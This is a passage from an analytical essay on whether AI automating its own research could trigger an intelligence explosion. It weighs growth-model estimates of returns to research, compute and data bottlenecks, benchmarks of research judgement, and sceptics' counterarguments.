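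The weak point in Solomonoff's argument is the assumption that a fixed number of researchers can keep halving the cost of computing every four years, no matter how many times it has already been halved. His evidence was the progress from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. But the effort put into computing grew enormously over that period, so that progress isn't evidence of what a fixed number of people could have done.

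### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones allowed for this in a 1995 model of economic growth, which Cunningham and colleagues and others now apply to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labor. Then:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers can divide the work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts that percentage by about a quarter. Solomonoff's simplest case has λ = 1 and β = 0.

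Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is above 0 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. To keep the growth rate steady, a field must add researchers fast enough for L^λ to grow as fast as A^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times each time research effort doubles. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

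Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C. If doubling the efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research, then L = C × A, and the equations become:

rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, which is the same as λ being greater than β, the growth rate rises with A. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.

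A toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the same condition without the algebra. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and the loop is dying out. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half, and the number of researchers in the model becomes infinite after eight months. The workforce doubles each time, so the loop speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

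Some papers define r differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both versions have their threshold at 1, but their values differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

The step L = C × A also depends on what A measures. It is exact if A measures how efficiently a trained AI system runs, because halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies. But algorithmic efficiency usually refers to training, and more efficient training gives a company better models, not more copies of the old one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, get the same equation for training only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable. *The Dynamics of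 Intelligence Explosions* adds that the model describes an explosion in the amount of labor, not in intelligence. The essay treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors smarter.

### Two loops worked through

In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. For every loop in the table, the first doubling takes six months, and only β varies.

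| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 13% shorter | the same | 15% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Time to improve 1,000-fold | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Time to improve a million-fold | 3.6 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| In the long run | diverges after 3.9 years | steady exponential growth | keeps slowing |

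The 3.9 years is the sum of a geometric series, 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.87), where 0.87 is 2^(−0.2). The accelerating and fading loops diverge mostly later on. An eightfold improvement takes about 16 months in the accelerating loop and 21 months in the fading one. An outside observer would have to tell the loops apart using measurements of algorithmic progress that differ by much more than that.

r determines whether the loop speeds up, but not how quickly. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes only 7 percent less time than the last, and the model diverges after 7.5 years instead of 3.9.

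A fading loop can also be very fast for a while. Forethought gives an example with r = 0.7 in which automation has already cut the first doubling to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first year. An r below 1 therefore means that the initial boost would not build on itself, but automating AI research could still make a large difference.

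A loop can keep speeding up without diverging. The Jones equation raises A to a fixed power, and with that form any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at some date. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example dA/dt = A × log A, where the growth rate rises forever yet A is finite at every date. In general, A reaches infinity at some date exactly when the times taken by all the successive small gains add up to a finite total. The equations also treat the feedback as instantaneous. If each trip round the loop takes some minimum time, A can't reach infinity by any date, however large r is.

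### Estimates of r

Because r compares doublings of efficiency with doublings of research, researchers can estimate it from the period when people did the research. The best-known evidence comparing research effort with progress comes from Bloom and colleagues (2020), economists who studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady progress took ever more research. For example, doubling chip density at the same pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

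This shows only that β is above 0, although people often treat it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Research increased 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times, so r was about 5. Forethought cites an r of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for GPUs, the chips that run most AI, from 2006 to 2022. Chip progress still was not explosive, because better chips did not turn into more chip designers. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measure inputs by spending, which covers equipment as well as labor, so these figures are too high to carry over to automated research.

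For software, the main estimates come from Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues (2024) surveyed methods for estimating such equations. Epoch used the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with the growth in efficiency. Forethought collects the results:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
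| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Computer vision, compute needed for training | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a standard optimisation method | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentiles for r run from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate does not rule out a loop that dies out. Forethought also gives a cruder estimate of around 4 for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. Forethought says to take this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

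Forethought's best guess from these figures was that r is roughly 1 to 4. This includes upward adjustments for improvements missing from the data, such as better use of a model after pretraining and entirely new abilities, each of which Forethought thought might as much as double r. It then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers had more computing power every year when they made the historical gains, while the loop has a fixed amount. These adjustments are all judgements, and they are as large as the gap between the estimates and the threshold.

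A later paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after allowing for fixed compute and for AI that gets smarter over time. It gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates once AI has taken over the research. This figure is not evidence separate from the estimated range of r, because the model spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of r, and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 then puts 58 percent of the probability above 1.

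Ho and Whitfill (2025) repeated the exercise for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if these estimates held after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

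### Why these estimates are weak

The average λ of 1.40 is a reason for caution, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. The equation usually includes λ to account for researchers getting in each other's way, which keeps it at 1 or below. The data may determine the ratio λ/β better than they determine either exponent, but the speed of the acceleration depends on both exponents. If the ratio stays at about 1.39, lowering λ to 1 lengthens Chan and colleagues' 17 months to 23, and lowering it to 0.6 lengthens them to 37.

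Research input is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill measure it by the number of papers published in a field. A narrow definition of the field leaves out papers from neighbouring fields that it borrows ideas from, while a broad one includes unrelated papers. Chan and colleagues note that the error could be in either direction, depending on whether the number of excluded researchers grew faster or slower than the number included.

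On the output side, the estimates for AI use training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on the cost of running the models. Nobody knows whether research improves the two equally. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. Finally, the estimates treat a smarter researcher only as a larger number of ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one, the model underestimates the value of gains in ability.

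The most serious problem is that computing power grew throughout the period. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from more computers for experiments, or from methods that only help in large training runs. If so, r would be lower with compute fixed.

The equation in Forethought's later paper treats research as a combination of labor and experiments, with labor's contribution raised to a power α (alpha). If compute for experiments stays fixed, α × λ/β has to exceed 1, rather than λ/β alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Companies that spend efficiently should spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, which suggests that α is about one third. That value reduces Ho and Whitfill's range for λ/β of 1.2 to 1.9 to a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for α × λ/β,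 well below the threshold.

This may reduce r too much. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. If the number of useful experiments rose in proportion to efficiency, r would return to the original 1.2 to 1.9. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out then depends less on the historical value of r than on whether small experiments can replace large ones. The historical record can't settle this, because researchers never had to work with a fixed supply of compute.

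All of this also assumes that the Jones equation, which economists fitted to economies growing by a few percent a year, still works far outside those conditions. In an intelligence explosion, the research workforce might grow a hundredfold in months, but some problems have to be solved in sequence no matter how many researchers are available. The estimates make an r above 1 hard to dismiss but don't come close to establishing it.

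### The threshold for partly automated research

The condition r > 1 applies when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a version for the present, when people still do part of it. They ask when progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three quantities is above 1:

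1. how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort;
2. how much research effort rises with AI capability;
3. how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

For the third quantity, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one extra point goes with roughly 15 percent more efficiency. For the first, efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year, so 15 percent more effort should produce 15 percent more efficiency. The second quantity is how much one extra point raises research effort, and it has to be about 15 percent for that point to lead to another.

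To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. The newer model scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, below the threshold of 15 percent, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

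Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes a gain for engineers, and labor is only one input to research, so total research effort rose by less. Both of these put the true average below 9 percent. But an average since early 2025 doesn't show any increase during that period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more now than at the start. Chan and colleagues, drawing on the same analysis, judge that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

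The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates of that rate range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. The table shows the same calculation for each estimate, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 1.5× | 42% |
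| Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | 2.5× | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues, used by Cunningham and colleagues | 3× | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 13% |
| Ho (2026) | 10× | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth has not sped up to match, each unit of effort is achieving less and the threshold is higher. The calculation is mainly useful for showing what to measure, and companies have published no data on how much they spend on running AI for research.

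The software loop also does not have to pass the threshold alone. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. In the version of the model that includes these economic loops, their strengths are added to that of the software loop, and the total has to exceed 1. At 9 percent per point, the software loop contributes a little under 0.6, so the economic loops would have to contribute a little over 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues list five more quantities that would have to be measured to check this, and they expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

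### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objection

Chalmers proposed an earlier and less mathematical form of the same condition in 2010. His proportionality thesis is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a 10 percent gain always makes possible another gain of at least 10 percent, the growth rate never falls, which corresponds to an r of 1 or more.

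The match is not exact, because Chalmers counts generations of machines, not years. If every generation took equally long, gains of 10 percent per generation would give steady exponential growth with no acceleration. That is enough for his argument, which only needs machines to get far beyond human level eventually. Even an r below 1 might be enough. In the fading loop worked out above, efficiency still improves a million-fold, but it takes 50 years. Chalmers's own example of failure, in which the gains halve each generation and soon run out, is much more severe than a Jones equation with r slightly below 1, where improvement slows but never stops.

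Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The gap in ability between them is fairly small, yet Turing's ideas helped produce the computer, while the average person designs nothing comparable. This makes it plausible that small gains in intelligence sometimes have large effects on design. But both people are within the human range, and Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing had not yet been discovered, so the comparison gives little reason to think that small gains would still have large effects after many rounds of improvement.

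In a 2024 paper, Thorstad argues that ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances, citing work by Bloom and colleagues. He argues that Chalmers and others have not shown why AI research should be an exception. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess.

The Jones equation partly answers the point about ideas, because it allows AI research to speed up even as each step gets harder, provided the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's evidence of falling research productivity therefore doesn't show that the loop would die out, and the chip industry, his best example, had an r well above 1. But this answer assumes that research labor grows in step with efficiency, which may not happen if compute is fixed.

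The problem with his point about linear gains is that whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that chess Elo ratings are a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which is based on the odds of winning. A program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves linearly in Elo but exponentially on the more basic measure, and nothing about the program shows which scale is right for intelligence.

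The same problem affects Chalmers's premise. Suppose that each generation of a program gains 100 Elo points, starting from 1,000. The gains in Elo are 10 percent, then 9 percent, then 8 percent, so the proportionality thesis fails. But if strength is measured by the odds of winning, each generation is about 1.8 times as strong as the last, and the thesis holds. Without an agreed scale, the claim that a system is 10 percent more intelligent has no definite meaning. The growth models avoid this problem by measuring efficiency in units of compute, but they model how much research labor there is and leave out most of what makes a researcher good.

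Thorstad's doubt that growth would keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude holds up better against these replies than his other points do. In Forethought's later paper, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero when software can improve no further, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated research system. If r starts at the paper's median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance. Progress therefore accelerates only until efficiency has improved by a factor of between 10 and about 460, then slows down. That is enough acceleration for a forecast of when machines will reach human level if AI takes over research when it is already close to human level at everything else. If AI takes over research while still far behind in other kinds of work, the loop has to keep going for longer, and the evidence is weakest for that longer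 period.

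## What could hold the loop back

Even if r is above 1, so that automated research labor grows faster than ideas get harder to find, the loop can stall if something else the research needs runs short. Step 5 of the argument assumes this won't happen. Besides diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues list three frictions: limited computing power and data, tasks that AI can't yet do, and slow processes that more researchers can't speed up. Each could become a bottleneck, an input that limits progress no matter how much the others grow.

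### Compute for experiments

AI researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it, so they need computers as well as ideas. Better software can give a company more automated researchers but not more chips. Those researchers have to run on the same chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. How much this slows the loop depends on whether careful thinking can replace testing.

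Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much total research effort grows if a laboratory adds labor but no compute, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

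| Research labor | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.3× | 3.2× | 1.8× | 1× |
| 100 times as much | 30× | 10× | 1.98× | 1× |
| 1,000 times as much | 266× | 32× | 1.998× | 1× |

When σ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double, even with unlimited labor.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude that if labor and compute are substitutes, the loop still speeds up when r is above 1. If they are complements, research effort hits a ceiling, and the loop can speed up only if β is below 0, which means that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

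Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during this period, so they could measure how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee. The response was strong enough to give an estimate of 2.58, which makes labor and compute good substitutes.

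But a test on a small model may reveal little about what works on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore re-estimated σ using the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that each company could run, instead of its total research compute. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though the price per operation fell. They got a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, adding labor without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

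Data from the same companies therefore give opposite answers, and Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. If total compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, so there is reason to doubt the 2.58. But the data behind the −0.10 are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant across all companies and years, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because the estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as those runs, not a third as much. The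 two ratios differ by a factor of 27, though they may be based on different definitions of training.

Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments to larger ones, and that more research could plausibly improve these methods. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this keeps the loop going only if AI can learn from experiments that keep getting smaller relative to frontier runs. A company that can learn from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run can do a thousand times as many, but that is a one-time gain, and the ceiling remains. Better training algorithms would not be enough in this model, because they make experiments and frontier runs more efficient in the same proportion.

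A fixed supply of compute could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model in which an algorithmic improvement helps only if there is enough training compute to use it. In this model, if compute is fixed, AI capability rises for a while and then stops. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If so, a company that could no longer add compute might find methods suited to the compute it had.

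AI companies could find out much more than outsiders can about what could hold the loop back. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Data and feedback from the world

Language models learn first from text, and the supply of text on the internet is growing slowly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that after 2028 the supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers also train models on examples of experts doing a task well, but people may struggle to produce useful examples for a system that already does the task better than they do.

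In mathematics and programming, developers have worked around both problems by having a model make many attempts at a task, using a computer to check which ones succeeded, and training the model on the results. This works best when checking is quick. A one-minute software test can run more than 500,000 times a year on a single computer, while a six-month medical trial can run twice. Researchers can run many trials at once, but each needs its own patients, staff and money. Chan and colleagues cite biology as one field where progress may depend on slower, noisier or costlier feedback.

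Much of AI research is closer to programming than to medicine, because an AI agent can change how a model trains, run the new version and see whether it learns faster. A shortage of data could therefore limit how much the loop helps other fields, but leave the loop itself running.

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by distinguishing narrow capabilities from broad ones. Only the narrow ones, which improve AI research, feed back into the loop. Whether the broad ones also accelerate depends on how much each further gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to them. If that amount shrinks because the necessary data don't exist, AI's progress could accelerate in AI research but not in other work. This is a particular problem for forecasts of HLMI, which requires machines to do every task.

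Researchers also disagree about how much of what is counted as algorithmic progress was really improvement in data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most of it was. On his account, developers got better at filtering internet text and spent heavily on data for the stages after pretraining. Filtering looks like a one-time gain, so past progress that came from it would overstate what an automated researcher could achieve with the same text. Ho and colleagues (2024) argue instead that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as more data. If so, a shortage of text should matter less.

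AI might also produce its own data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' scenario, in which AI first automates its own research. Within a few months, it generates data and practice environments for its successors and develops an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do, which would greatly reduce the need for data. But the scenario assumes that skill at easily checked AI research will lead to such an algorithm, which may be quite a different kind of discovery. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will improve benchmark scores without making such breakthroughs, though they also allow that a system built to raise those scores might find a much more efficient way to learn.

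### Work that resists automation

Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of a research project and does it instantly. People still need as long as before for the other 10 percent, so the project takes a tenth of the time and runs ten times as fast. In reality AI also needs some time for its part, which keeps the speed-up below tenfold:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left to people + share automated ÷ speed of AI relative to people)

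| Share automated | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

With 90 percent of the work automated, making AI ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 5.3 times to 9.2 times. Automating nine tenths of the remaining work then raises it to 50 times. Without that further automation, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold however fast the AI becomes, and this limit already assumes that people spend all their time on the remaining tenth.

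The formula also assumes the project needs the same mix of work as before. A company might get past the limit by doing less of the part that needs people, for instance by having AI test twenty ideas instead of asking a senior researcher to choose one. But that uses more compute, which may be scarce too.

Cunningham and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to algorithms. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total cost to 55 percent, so overall efficiency rises 1.8 times. Another tenfold improvement brings the total gain to 1.98 times, and it can never exceed 2. Progress speeds up and then stalls, which they call a "growth spurt", unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

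A growth spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its natural limit. Code that runs at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. While a growth spurt lasts, it can meet the mathematical condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so in early data it could easily look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

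The limits in the table apply to a fixed share of automated work. If AI repeatedly halves the remaining human share, from 10 percent to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20, 40 and 80. Chan and colleagues report that Davidson and colleagues (2026) found that if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware research, it could in principle trigger an intelligence explosion despite the bottlenecks.

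Cunningham and colleagues' framework covers several kinds of research that feed into one another, along with the economic growth that pays for them. It puts the strengths of all these links into a matrix. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the network as a whole amplifies its own growth, is above 1. Better hardware or higher revenue can therefore make up for a weak software loop. The framework gives a sufficient condition for acceleration, but it doesn't show that automation will be fast enough to meet it.

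*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a simple model of automation in which every 1 percent improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. Combined with the Jones equation, this gives a rough estimate of how fast automation must be for the loop to speed up. Suppose human work is the only bottleneck, so that halving the human share doubles research effort. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency halves that share, research effort grows in step with efficiency, as it does under full automation, and the loop speeds up when r is above 1. If each doubling cuts the share by only a third, r has to be above about 1.7.

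This calculation is optimistic because it leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments. It also fails if there is even one essential task that AI never learns to do, since the human share then stops falling and the speed-up is limited again. Chan and colleagues say that there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow progress.

### Judging which research is worth doing

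Deciding which ideas to pursue might stay difficult. Researchers often call this ability taste, and it matters more when compute is scarce, because a company that can test only a few ideas has to choose them well.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to pick the one that a researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would make the same choice as the first 77 percent of the time. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, and almost all the others were statistically close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

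The models near chance included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark is small, and each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the scores don't show which model has better judgement. But they suggest that models can improve greatly at other work without improving much at judgement.

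*TASTE*, however, measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could still score low. Researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before the discussions, and Baig and colleagues reached 77 percent by keeping only pairs where the researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

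Some of the models' mistakes also look fixable. The models gave proposals too much credit for answering the question that had prompted them, although the instructions said not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 also improved from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to reason.

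In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025. The study compared these with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models often chose similar topics and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals lower than the human papers, and the gap was largest for expected success. Proposals with ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst, which makes it less likely that the models had found good ideas that people had missed. The comparison probably favors the human papers, because researchers tend not to publish ideas that fail.

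Other evidence is more favorable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas received high ratings compared with human ones. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI predicts better than experts which ideas will work or which next steps are worth taking. Choosing the next step in a project with a measurable goal may be easier for AI than deciding whether a project is worth starting. If so, AI could take over much of the day-to-day direction of research while people still choose the projects.

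### How long each generation takes

Solomonoff's simplest loop reaches infinity in four years because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, with no lower limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines what happens if there is a limit. It defines the generation time as the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. If the generation time is always at least three months, no more than four generations fit into a year. AI capability is then finite at every date, even if each generation improves on the last by an enormous factor.

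The table compares three invented loops.

| Improvement in each generation | Generation time | Total improvement after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 months | 10,000-fold | 100 million-fold |
| 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold, and so on | 3 months | 10^10-fold | 10^36-fold |
| The same fixed amount added | 3 months, then half as long each time | infinite after 6 months | – |

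The first loop grows exponentially. The second eventually outgrows any exponential but has no vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes to infinity. The third has one, even though its improvements are the least impressive, because the time between its generations shrinks towards zero.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when the time between generations can't get any shorter. After that, growth could stay faster than exponential only if the factor of improvement kept increasing from one generation to the next.

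Training is the most obvious source of delay. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more, so a company that trained every generation from scratch would complete about four generations a year even if AI did the rest of the research instantly. It could save time by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining. More efficient algorithms would also let it reach a given level of ability with a shorter run, but it couldn't use the same efficiency gain to train a better model. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much time these workarounds could save.

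Hardware takes much longer to improve than software, because companies need years to build factories and manufacture new chips. An explosion that depended on better hardware, as in one version of the argument by Davidson and colleagues, would therefore have a much longer generation time than one driven by software alone.

If each generation took at least three months, an intelligence explosion could not happen within days, but a single year could still bring several years' worth of ordinary progress. A forecast of human-level machine intelligence may depend more on the size of each improvement than on whether the generation time can approach zero.

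### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself even before it reaches such limits. He estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. He still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, but he argues that companies may need better AI just to keep progress at its present pace.

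*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on Noahpinion, the blog that published Naam's essay, summarises his reasons. Data from OpenAI show that AI can automate only short parts of the research process. Each gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the last, and faster progress requires exponentially more compute and money. Naam also sees no sign that AI progress is accelerating.

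His estimate is much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose model he uses. They estimate a gain of 9 percent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is more than half the 15 percent threshold. If that threshold is right, his shortfall of 5 to 10 times means that each point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent, or about 27 to 60 percent over the 16 points gained since February 2025. The 9 percent depends on a self-reported productivity gain that is probably too high, so the true value could be between the two estimates.

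Naam's claim that there is no acceleration is more doubtful. According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also consider an explosion unlikely, but they find that AI progress has accelerated, though at a rising cost per unit of progress. METR also found an acceleration at Anthropic and guesses that AI caused most of it.

In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam questions whether running many copies of an AI system would help as much as the growth models assume. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents helps a system solve many problems faster but does much less to help it solve harder ones, and these gains may level off. This would mean a low λ in the Jones equation. If λ were 0.1, for example, a thousand times as many AI researchers would only double the rate of progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that adding agents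 and compute produces more repetition and waste.

Naam acknowledges that there is little experimental data so far, and his evidence comes from current models. At least one result points the other way: OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and many people credit a large group of agents working together. A single success doesn't show how quickly the returns diminish, but it makes it harder to argue that groups of agents are useful only for speed.

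Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet made research productive enough to trigger an explosion, but they expect the gap to keep narrowing. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at a running cost similar to today's, one leading company's current compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. They argue that this could matter because progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers.

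That comparison doesn't show that adding researchers would help equally, because a company can depend on its researchers and still gain little from adding more. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, cutting research labor to a tenth reduces research effort by 82 percent, but increasing labor tenfold less than doubles effort, raising it by 82 percent.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he notes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but that AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many improvements within reach of a sufficiently persistent researcher. However, a mathematician can check a proof without training a new model, while an AI researcher usually has to run an experiment. Patel's comparison is therefore strongest if small experiments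 are enough, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle with their data.

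## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Companies now publish figures on how much AI helps to build its successors, so the case for steps 3 and 4 no longer depends entirely on growth models. The figures measure four different things:

- the share of code that AI writes;
- how much more research one worker gets done with AI than without it;
- how fast a company's models improve compared with an earlier period;
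- whether the loop sustains itself without extra staff or chips.

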